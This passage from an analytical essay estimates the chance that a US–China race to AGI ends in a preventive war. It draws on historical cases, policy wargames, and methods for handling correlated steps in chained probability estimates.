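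This concerned Kennedy himself, not just junior staff doing contingency planning. In January 1963 his national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes the huge intelligence effort that the administration also began. Historians still disagree about how close Kennedy came to a decision. Some think he told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, including military action if necessary, while others think he had no specific plan in mind. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

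Kennedy's restraint toward China is weak evidence about what leaders would do in the AI case. An analyst could cite it to argue for a low probability, since Kennedy feared the Chinese bomb, had far stronger forces, and faced a country that could not reply with nuclear weapons, yet the United States held back. But a Chinese bomb was never going to let China dictate terms to the United States. In Powell's terms, the costs of war were moderate and the shift in power was small, whereas leaders in the AI case might expect both to be very large.

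The Soviet case of 1969 fits better, because both countries had nuclear weapons and their troops had already fought on the border. But the Soviet arsenal was vastly larger, and Moscow could hope to destroy most of China's few weapons in one strike. China could not hope to do that to the United States today. If the Soviet Union held back under those conditions, China should be more reluctant to attack. The stakes again differ, though, because China in 1969 was not about to overtake the Soviet Union.

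The recent strikes on Iran show that two governments with good intelligence and strong air forces were willing to use force. The strikes are least useful for predicting what nuclear-armed rivals would do, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than either attacker.

### What players do in exercises

Exercises let researchers watch people respond to a scenario in which AGI is close and a rival appears to be ahead, but the players know that nobody will die.

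*Two Moonshots* is one of a series of exercises that the research organisation RAND calls "Day After AGI". According to RAND, each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An actor playing the national security adviser leads the meeting. Staff present possible courses of action, and the players agree on a recommendation for the president.

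In the first turn of *Two Moonshots*, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs, in which players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage called for a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

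This is roughly what Powell's condition predicts, since belief in a lasting advantage corresponds to q. But the players most often proposed measures far short of a military attack, such as more capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. Their first instinct when a rival launched a moonshot was to speed up their own AI development. A country with less money and fewer chips would have less to gain from speeding up.

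*Two Moonshots* provides little direct evidence on the fifth step as worded here, because nobody played the Chinese leadership. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and international partners, so RAND has plenty of other material to draw on.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, which a group of academics has run since 2019, players act as rival governments and the heads of AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the frontrunner from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this worry has grown over time. This is the most direct evidence from any exercise that leaders can choose force in this situation.

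Turning "sometimes" into a probability is hard, partly because the people running the game influence what happens in it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game's designers set those odds, and the players had to react to them. Players may also choose force because it makes the game more interesting. An analyst can use such games to learn which arguments lead people towards force, but should not use them to estimate how often leaders would attack.

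### Rehearsing an American intervention

The United States could also be the lagging state. In Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report, CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Intervention would make most sense in the second phase, but he warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. American leaders could then miss the moment to act, or act on a false alarm.

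Readers can easily mistake a recommendation to rehearse a decision for a recommendation to attack. The OECD notice *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, which an AI system wrote for a database of AI incidents, describes the CNAS report as suggesting such strikes. The recommendations in CNAS's own summary include the exercise and diplomatic channels with China on AI, but not strikes. The two countries' leaders had told their representatives to set up those channels after a meeting in Beijing in May 2026.

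The exercise would give analysts better evidence of how American officials might decide, which they need for a separate chain with the United States as the attacker. It could also affect the Chinese chain. If Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was preparing to stop Chinese AI by force, they would have more reason to expect a dominant United States to use its power against China, and so more to gain from attacking first.

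### Putting numbers on the step

The fifth step covers anything from hacking to missile strikes, so a single probability would hide important differences. The ranges below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the first four steps have happened, with a required delay of six months. Attacks are grouped by the most severe kind of force that China uses. The third column estimates the probability that at least 1,000 people then die in the fighting within a year, which the end event proposed earlier also requires.

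| Most severe force used | Chance that leaders choose it | Chance that at least 1,000 people then die | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or deniable sabotage | 30–75% | 1–5% | 0.3–3.8% |
| Open conventional strikes on American soil | 2–20% | 60–90% | 1.2–18% |

The range for sabotage is high because governments already hack one another and because leaders who reach this step expect to lose a great deal by waiting. The range for open strikes is much lower because no state has openly struck a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear programme outside a war. Its upper end matches the 20 percent that the commenter on Delaney's post gave for direct strikes. Patell and Guest put work by Burdette and colleagues at the low end of published views on preventive conflict, and an analyst who agreed with that work would choose a figure near the bottom of both ranges.

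The death tolls of past attacks vary just as widely. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor killed 11 people. The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 were part of a 12-day war in which more than 1,000 people died in Iran, by its government's count. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s might well have started a war. Strikes on American soil would probably fall at the deadly end of this range, since an American president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate.

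Adding the two products gives a chance of about 1.5 to 22 percent that the first four steps lead to a war with at least 1,000 deaths. Open strikes account for about four fifths of the total at both ends of the range, even though leaders are much less likely to choose them than to choose sabotage.

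## Allowing for steps that rise and fall together

A chain gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and that is hard to do. To estimate the probability of the fifth step, an analyst has to picture a world in which AGI is near, the United States leads, Beijing thinks the lead is decisive and its generals have a workable plan, and then judge what Chinese leaders would do. That world may be very unlike today's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying conditional probabilities, warns that people may struggle to imagine how they would update if the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about chained estimates in general.

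### What links the steps

A shared cause makes several steps more likely at once. The most important shared cause in this chain is probably the pace of AI progress. Fast progress brings AGI nearer. It also tends to widen the leading state's advantage, and a lead that is growing quickly is more likely to look decisive. It gives the leading state less time to move its data centres underground or spread them out, so an attack is more likely to be workable. If the lagging state's leaders expect to be overtaken within a year or two, they also have more reason to use force soon.

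Hostility over Taiwan is another shared cause. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders would find attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States "less outlandish" if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. They would also be quicker to assume the worst about an American lead, so hostility affects the third step as well as the fifth.

Steps can also be linked because leaders think ahead. A government that might want to attack in two years will tell its planners to start preparing now, so workable options are more likely to exist when leaders are inclined to use them. The strength of a belief can link steps too. Delaney expects China's willingness to escalate to depend on how convinced it is that it faces disempowerment, which ties the third step directly to the fifth.

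These are all examples of positive dependence. The engineering textbook *Risk Assessment* uses that term when the failure of one component makes another more likely to fail. Here the "failures" are steps towards war.

### A calculation with two worlds

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose AI progress has a 30 percent chance of being fast and a 70 percent chance of being slow. Each step has one probability in the fast world and another in the slow world. Within each world the steps are independent, so the pace of progress accounts for all the dependence between them.

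| Step | Fast world | Slow world | Weighted average | Chance that the world is fast, given the earlier steps | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI comes near | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 30% | 0.55 |
| 2. Others see one leader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 3. The lead looks decisive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 59% | 0.55 |
| 4. Workable options exist | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 85% | 0.67 |
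| 5. Leaders choose force | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.111 | 89% | 0.27 |
| Product | 0.136 | 0.0007 | 0.009 | | 0.041 |

To get the right answer, the analyst multiplies down each world's column and weights the two products:

P(all five) = 0.3 × 0.136 + 0.7 × 0.0007 = 0.041

So the chance of all five steps is 4.1 percent, and nearly 99 percent of it comes from the fast world.

Now suppose the analyst estimates the overall probability of each step separately, using the weighted averages. For the fifth step, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.111. Each of these unconditional probabilities is correct, but their product is only 0.9 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 4.6.

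The last two columns show what went wrong. Before anything has happened, the chance of being in the fast world is 30 percent. The probability that the world is fast and AGI comes near is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is slow and AGI comes near is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If AGI comes near, the chance that the world is fast is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.28), or 49 percent. The second step then has a probability of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.75, compared with 0.69 when averaged using the original 30 percent chance of a fast world.

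Each further step is more evidence of fast progress. The third step provides the most, because it is four times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. It raises the chance of being in the fast world from 59 to 85 percent. After the fourth step, that chance is 89 percent. The probability of the fifth step, that leaders choose force, is then 0.89 × 0.3 + 0.11 × 0.03 = 0.27, more than twice the average of 0.11. Multiplying the conditional probabilities (0.55, 0.75, 0.55, 0.67 and 0.27) gives 4.1 percent again.

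Most of the error comes from the fifth and last step. An analyst who used the averages for the first four steps but the correct 0.27 for the fifth would get about 2.2 percent. This is a problem because the fifth step also requires the analyst to imagine more than any other.

The analyst also needs to condition each step on all the earlier ones, not just the one before it. If the analyst estimates the probability of force given only workable options, the probability of workable options given only a belief in a decisive lead, and so on, the product is about 1.5 percent. Workable options are nearly as common in the slow world as in the fast one, so their presence alone is little evidence of the pace of progress.

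### Steps that pull in opposite directions

A cause can also make one step more likely and another less likely. For two steps A and B in two worlds with weights w and 1 − w, the exact result is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of A in the two worlds, and b₁ and b₂ are those of B. If both steps are more likely in the same world, the last term is positive and multiplying the averages gives too low an answer. If A is more likely in one world and B in the other, the term is negative and the answer is too high.

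Multiplying the average probabilities of two steps could overstate the risk if the United States pulled ahead so fast that China saw the danger too late. Suppose, for illustration, that American progress is equally likely to be explosive or steady. If it is explosive, Chinese leaders have a 90 percent chance of concluding that the lead is decisive, but only a 10 percent chance of having time for a workable attack. If it is steady, the chances are 30 and 70 percent. The averages are 60 and 40 percent, which multiply to 24 percent. The true probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 15 percent.

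Delaney describes a similar trade-off. If AI takes off too quickly, China may be taken by surprise, and if it takes off too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. If he is right, the risk of a preventive attack is highest at an intermediate speed, and sorting takeoffs into only "fast" and "slow" could hide this.

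A small chance of an explosive takeoff would not cancel the positive dependence in the five-step example, though. Suppose a third of the fast world's weight moves to an explosive world with the same probabilities except at the fourth step, where the probability is 0.1 instead of 0.7. The total drops from 4.1 to 3.0 percent. Multiplying the averages now gives 0.8 percent, which is still much too low.

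A visible danger can also prompt people to reduce it. If AGI is plainly near and rivals are alarmed, the leading state has more reason to harden its data centres, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, and both sides have more reason to negotiate. Alarm would then raise the probability of the third step while lowering that of the fourth and fifth. The RAND exercises provide a little support for this, since the players who worried most about AI safety were willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. But hardening takes years and a crisis may unfold in months, so negotiation is more likely to come in time.

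Deterrence creates negative dependence of another kind. If Washington stayed out of the race because it expected an attack, as Delaney suggests it might, AGI would be less likely to come near in the cases where China was most willing to use force. An American race to AGI is therefore some evidence that Washington did not expect an attack, and Washington might be right. An analyst who estimates the probability of the fifth step from China's general resolve alone will put it too high.

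Experts disagree about whether some shared causes raise or lower the risk. Sarah Kreps holds that a faster race could be safer, but Miles Brundage argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that speed itself is destabilising, because competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

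The two-world example assumes that Brundage is right, since it makes leaders ten times as likely to choose force in the fast world. Suppose instead that Kreps is right and the long wait in the slow world leads to more miscalculation. The fifth step could then have a probability of 0.03 in the fast world and about 0.146 in the slow one, which keeps its average at 0.111. With every other number unchanged, the total falls from 4.1 to about 0.65 percent, and the 0.9 percent from multiplying the averages is now too high.

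Secrecy is just as hard to classify. It makes the second step less likely, because other governments can't see who is ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that it also makes bargaining harder, because states that disagree about their relative strength will disagree about what settlement is fair. That would make force more likely. But the essay also says that openness could backfire by showing a rival how far behind it is. An analyst who is unsure whether the correlation between the steps is positive or negative should calculate the total both ways and report both results.

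### Separate chains for separate scenarios

The simplest way to handle a shared cause is to divide the future into a few scenarios, as in the two-world example. The scenarios cannot overlap and must together cover every possibility. The analyst gives each scenario a weight, writes a chain of conditional probabilities for it, multiplies the chain's product by the weight, and adds up the results. Scenarios make the estimating easier because people find it more natural to answer "what would Beijing do if American AI research were going four times as fast as in 2025?" than to update in their heads on four earlier steps.

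The scenarios need definitions as clear as those of the steps. "Fast progress" could mean that an outside evaluator such as METR finds that, before 2030, a leading company's progress on well-defined tasks reaches at least four times its 2024–25 pace. Without such a definition, the analyst may think of a mild speed-up when choosing the scenario's weight and of an intelligence explosion when estimating the probability of each step, which would make the total too high.

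Using several scenarios requires more estimates. One chain of five steps needs five probabilities, while two scenarios need ten, plus a weight. If the analyst also splits each scenario by whether there is open hostility over Taiwan, the resulting four scenarios need 20 probabilities and three weights. An AI-driven preventive war has never happened, so nobody has good evidence for all 23 numbers.

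It is therefore worth checking whether another split changes the answer. Suppose, again for illustration, that the fast world has a 20 percent chance of open hostility over Taiwan. The third and fifth steps have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.7 with hostility, and 0.76 and 0.2 without it. Their averages in the fast world are still 0.8 and 0.3, so the split adds only the link between the two steps. The total rises from 4.1 to 4.4 percent. In this example, the analyst would do better to spend the time estimating the weight of the fast world, since doubling that weight would roughly double the total.

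Taiwan adds so little here because the third step is already likely in the fast world, so hostility can't raise its probability much. The pace of progress matters so much because it changes the probabilities of all five steps, two of them by a factor of four or more. A shared cause is worth modeling with separate scenarios if it greatly changes the probabilities of several uncertain steps.

### Bayesian networks

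A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each event or condition and an arrow wherever one directly affects the probability of another. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the nodes that point to it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends such networks partly because they make a model's assumptions easy to inspect. The two-world example is a small Bayesian network in which one node, the pace of progress, has an arrow to each of the five steps.

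A network saves the analyst work when some arrows are missing. Suppose that the pace of progress affects all five steps but hostility over Taiwan affects only the third and fifth. The first, second and fourth steps then need two probabilities each, and the third and fifth need four each. Adding one probability for each of the two causes, which the analyst treats as independent, brings the total to 16, compared with 23 for four separate scenarios. However, if the analyst has left out an arrow that should be there, the network will be wrong with no visible sign of the error.

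The network also makes it easy to use new evidence. If METR reported another doubling in the pace of AI research, the analyst would raise the probability of fast progress, and software would recalculate the other probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does something similar for ransomware attacks. Its networks include AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. These scores account for some of the correlation between the stages of an attack, because an AI system that is good at one stage tends to be good at others. The model gives an overall chance of a successful attack, but its simplified structure can't give the chance of success at one stage given success at another. A war model with a similar simplification would give the overall chance of war, but not the chance that China would attack once it had a workable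 plan.

The tables grow quickly because a yes-or-no step with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, so a step with five causes needs 32. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current risk models avoid the problem by assuming that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. They note that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. But they warn that modelling the links can add numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Experts at the workshop doubted that complex models are worth building when the data are poor.

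Standard networks can't contain loops, either. China's decision to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond, and the American decision to race depends on whether it expects China to attack. A modeller can avoid this loop by giving each government's expectations their own node, which comes before the other side's actual decision. Another option is to repeat the whole network for each year, but this requires many more probabilities.

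A method called a copula lets the analyst keep the unconditional probabilities and add separate numbers for how strongly the steps move together. This suits an analyst who already has trustworthy estimates of those probabilities, for example from forecasting markets. But five steps could require ten correlations, and few people have an intuition for what a correlation of 0.4 between "the lead looks decisive" and "leaders choose force" would mean.

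### Common-cause adjustments from reactor safety

Nuclear engineers have to solve the same problem for backup equipment. A reactor may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but a flood or a maintenance error could disable both. The beta-factor model deals with this by assuming that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both pumps at once. If each pump fails with probability q, then approximately:

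P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose q is 1 percent and β is 10 percent. The first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so both pumps fail about 0.11 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent if the failures were independent. A fairly small shared cause therefore makes the double failure about 11 times as likely. According to *Risk Assessment*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model for calculating how often safety systems will fail when needed.

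The model does not transfer neatly to a chain about war, because the steps are not identical components and a shared cause such as fast progress makes them more likely without making them all happen. One can adapt it roughly by assuming that some cause makes all five steps happen together, that it accounts for a fraction β of the cases in which leaders choose force, and that the steps are otherwise independent. With the averages from the two-world example, the total is about 1.9 percent if β is 10 percent and about 3.9 percent if β is 30 percent. The total depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate for AI races. Reactor analysts can estimate such factors from decades of recorded equipment failures, but there is no comparable record of AI races.

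A method for human error fits a sequence of steps better. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, raises the probability that an operator makes a second mistake after making a first. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its equations as a single formula:

P(second error given first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the probability of the second error if the two are independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. THERP has five fixed levels. Applying each of them to every step after the first, starting from the averages in the two-world example, gives these totals:

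| THERP level | Degree of dependence | Probability of all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0.9% |
| Low | 5% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 14% | 2.8% |
| High | 50% | 13.9% |
| Complete | 100% | 55% |

The right answer, 4.1 percent, lies between the moderate and high levels and corresponds to a dependence of about 21 percent. An analyst who didn't know the answer would have to choose between 2.8 and 13.9 percent by judgement.

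There is little evidence to guide that choice. Yang and Park point out that the five levels never had a documented basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions by student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, and got values from about 20 to 100 percent. Each value rests on only 12 to 16 trials and on one or two cases in which both actions failed, so the individual figures are very uncertain. Still, nothing in these results suggests that one level would suit every pair of steps. The formula also can't represent negative dependence, so it couldn't be used for the case in which China notices an American lead too late.

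THERP is still a quick way to check an estimate built from unconditional probabilities. If moving from zero to moderate dependence triples the total, as it does here, the analyst should write separate scenarios.

Applying such an adjustment to probabilities that are already conditional, such as the illustrative ranges given earlier for the five steps, would be a mistake because it counts the same dependence twice. In the two-world example, applying the moderate level to the correct conditional probabilities would raise the total from 4.1 to 7.2 percent.

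## How the choice of numbers moves the result

Two analysts can agree on the steps, handle the conditional probabilities correctly and still reach totals that differ by a factor of several hundred. The table gives illustrative numbers, not forecasts, for one analyst who is sceptical that AI will lead to a preventive war and another who is worried that it will.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried analyst | Ratio | Share of the gap |
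|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI comes near | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 2. Others see one leader | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 3. The lead looks decisive | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 4. Workable options exist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 5. Leaders choose force | 0.02 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 43% |
| Product | 0.036% | 12% | about 330 | 100% |

The five ratios multiply to about 330, so their logarithms add up to ln 330. Each step's share of the gap can therefore be measured as the logarithm of its ratio divided by ln 330. For the fifth step, the share is ln 12.5 / ln 330, or about 43 percent.

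The analysts' estimates are closest on the fifth step, where they differ by 23 percentage points, compared with 50 on the third and fourth. But because the probabilities are multiplied, the gap between the analysts' totals depends on the ratios between their estimates, and a small difference between two low numbers can be a large ratio. Adding 10 points to the sceptic's first number would raise the total by a sixth, while adding 10 points to the last would multiply it by six.

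The measurements of AI progress described earlier are relevant mainly to the first two steps. If the two analysts agreed completely on those steps, their totals would still differ by a factor of about 117. If they instead agreed only on the fifth step, their totals would differ by a factor of 27.

These shares are specific to this pair of analysts, and another pair might disagree mostly about whether an attack would work. But the illustrative ranges proposed earlier for each step produce a similar pattern. If one analyst took the low end of every range and another took the high end, the chance that leaders attack and at least 1,000 people die would account for about 43 percent of the gap, and the third step for another 26 percent.

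### Avoiding extreme numbers

Many people hesitate to give a probability of 97 percent or 1 percent because it sounds overconfident. When the probabilities are multiplied together, this caution can raise or lower the result.

If five steps each have a true probability of 0.95, their product is about 0.77. An analyst who reports 0.8 for each, to be safe, gets about 0.33. If instead the last step has a true probability of 0.01 and the analyst reports 0.05, with the other four estimates correct, the total is five times too high.

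If a chain contains both likely and unlikely steps, the error in an unlikely step can easily outweigh the errors in the likely ones. If four steps each have a true probability of 0.95 and a fifth has 0.01, the correct answer is 0.8 percent. Reporting 0.8 for each of the first four and 0.05 for the last gives 2 percent. It would take ten steps reported at 0.8 instead of 0.95 to cancel the fivefold error in the last step.

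The same habit can hide the size of a disagreement. Suppose the sceptic and the worried analyst each moved all their numbers halfway towards 0.5. The worried analyst's total would fall from 12 to 7.4 percent, and the sceptic's would rise from 0.036 to 1 percent. Their totals would then differ by a factor of about seven, although their real views differ by a factor of 330.

AI forecasters may also tend to stay close to 50 percent. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 yes-or-no questions to four AI models that are now old. When the prompt asked only for a probability, the answers were on average only 13 percentage points from 50. Some answers near 50 were reasonable because several questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. Telling the models to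 use Bayesian reasoning moved their answers to an average of 20 points from 50 but made them significantly less accurate.

More recent models have shown a different bias, toward overestimating how likely events are. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), several models forecast about 1,500 real events. Their average probabilities were between 37 and 42 percent, but only 29 percent of the events happened. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". An analyst who used such models to estimate steps with deadlines might therefore get an overall probability that was too high, even if each estimate looked reasonable.

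### Adding steps

Five steps with a probability of 0.6 each give a product of 7.8 percent, and ten give 0.6 percent. If the ten steps are just the same five described in more detail, both totals estimate the same risk, so at least one is wrong. This is how the multiple-stage fallacy works: someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability.

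When an analyst splits a step S into two parts, A and B, that must both happen, the chain rule requires:

P(S) = P(A) × P(B given A)

When a step is split in two, each part has to be at least as likely as the original step, and usually more likely. If a step with a probability of 0.6 is split into two equally likely parts, each needs a probability of about 0.775. With five parts, each needs about 0.90, and with ten, about 0.95. People who avoid extreme numbers will find it hard to assign 0.95 ten times in a row, so their estimates for long chains are especially likely to come out too low.

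The worried analyst could split the fifth step into "Chinese leaders order final preparations for an attack" and "they then order the attack itself". Giving each part 0.5 would preserve the original 0.25. A likely mistake is to give the preparations 0.5 but keep 0.25 for the attack, because that was the analyst's original number for leaders choosing force. This would halve the original estimate to 0.125. Leaders who have already ordered final preparations have overcome some of their reluctance, so the probability of the attack should be higher than 0.25.

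A split can also lower the total for a good reason. While writing down the two parts, the analyst might realise that Chinese leaders would need the agreement of military commanders who doubted the plan. If the original 0.25 overlooked this obstacle, it was too high and the analyst should lower it. The equation shows that the three numbers cannot all be right, but it does not show which is wrong.

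*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same rule as a test. When a forecaster's probabilities break the rule, the paper calculates bets that would earn an arbitrageur the same profit in every outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to A, 60 percent to B given A, and 50 percent to both, when the product is 36 percent. At those odds, an arbitrageur could make three bets:

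- Sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if both happen, for 50 cents.
- Buy a ticket that pays $1 if B happens, for 60 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen.
- Buy a ticket that pays 60 cents if A happens, for 36 cents.

The arbitrageur makes 14 cents whether both happen, only A happens, or A doesn't happen. An analyst can use the rule without betting by estimating a step as a whole one day and in parts on another, then comparing the answers.

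### When the inputs are uncertain

Few analysts would commit to a probability of exactly 0.02 or 0.25 for the fifth step, because the right number depends on facts they don't know, such as how much Chinese leaders trust their nuclear deterrent. Analysts can instead give each step a range of possible values and calculate the range of totals, but the average total can then be very different from the typical total.

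Suppose each step is equally likely to have the sceptic's value or the worried analyst's, and that the five values are independent. This gives 32 equally likely combinations. Their products have a mean of 1.8 percent and a median of about 0.7 percent, and 22 of the 32 are below the mean. A single low probability keeps the whole product low, because none of the others can be greater than 1. The few combinations in which every step is fairly likely pull the mean up.

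The mean is easy to calculate here. For independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

0.775 × 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.135 = 0.018

As in the two-world example, this gives too low an answer if the values rise and fall together. If the sceptic and the worried analyst each have an even chance of being right about all five steps, the mean is 6 percent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of such methods, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors in their components.

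### Bates's essay on AI risk

In 2022, Alex Bates, a health economist, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest on the future of AI. Bates used the difference between mean and median to argue that the risk from out-of-control AI was probably lower than most people in the field thought. In a survey, 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk gave conditional probabilities for six steps leading from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe. The steps were adapted from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The averages ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and their product was 18.7 percent.

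Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no signs of alien civilisations. More than half of the simulated totals were below 3 percent, while about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, but the ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6 percent.

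Much of the drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from the type of average rather than from taking uncertainty into account. Bates used the geometric mean of odds for both figures. For two probabilities, this means converting them to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting back. For 1 percent and 50 percent, the result is about 9 percent, whereas the ordinary mean is 25.5 percent.

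This average gives extra weight to answers close to 0 or 1. It therefore raised Bates's figures for steps that most respondents thought very likely, and lowered the figure for the final products, many of which were tiny. Because Bates drew the six answers independently, multiplying the ordinary means of the steps without running simulations should give about 9.6 percent, nearly the same as the mean of the simulations.

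The simulation also mixes different people's answers, combining a pessimist's answer on one step with an optimist's on the next. But a respondent who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. When readers raised this problem, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers. The ordinary mean of those products was about 17.3 percent, nearly double the simulation's mean, and the geometric mean of odds was about 2.3 percent.

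### Which average a decision needs

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a war needs the arithmetic mean of the estimates. Suppose there were 1,000 rivalries like the one between the United States and China. If the true chance of a preventive attack were the sceptic's 0.036 percent in half of them and the worried analyst's 12 percent in the other half, about 60 rivalries, or 6 percent, would lead to an attack. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 0.7 percent, so a government that relied on it would prepare for about seven attacks.

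The median describes the typical case. If 600 of the rivalries had the low risk and 400 the high one, the median would be 0.036 percent and most rivalries would be very safe, but there would still be 48 attacks.

Bates recommends looking at the whole distribution, which helps when a government can learn more before it has to act. If research could show whether the sceptic or the worried analyst was right, the government could save its money in the safe case and spend heavily in the dangerous one. Bates therefore urges funders to put more effort into finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. The value of that research depends on how far apart the possibilities are, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

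The geometric mean of odds has done well in tests on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions, so it is a reasonable way to pool several experts' answers to one question. But once the analyst has a set of possible values and a weight for each, the expected number of wars still depends on their weighted arithmetic mean.

An analyst multiplying conditional probabilities should enter the mean at each step, even if another value seems most likely. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the right number for the fifth step is 2 percent and a 25 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The mean is 6.5 percent, so entering 2 percent, the most likely value, would make the final estimate less than a third of what it should be.

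Simulating thousands of totals does not make the inputs any better. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a system for training AI forecasters, tells them to calculate chained conditional probabilities only in code, and to skip the code if they would have to invent the inputs, because the result would still be a guess.

### How people judge compound events

A chain of conditional probabilities is only worth building if people judge the whole event less accurately when they estimate it directly. The classic evidence that they do comes from *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), in which participants chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. For example, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red.

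Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90 percent red, which has a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷), to betting on a single draw with a 50 percent chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. They overestimated the chance that every draw would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be. The probability of each separate draw seems to have biased their judgement towards it.

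Someone who directly estimates the probability of a five-step route to war may therefore put it too high, especially if each step sounds likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct that. But people in the marble experiments were told the probability of each draw, and nobody knows the probability of any step towards an AI war.

Bates's survey shows how hard it is to tell whether a direct estimate or a product is more accurate when the true probabilities of the steps are unknown. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the steps. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The direct estimates may have been too high, as Bar-Hillel's results suggest, and the products may have been too low because people avoided high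 numbers for the steps.

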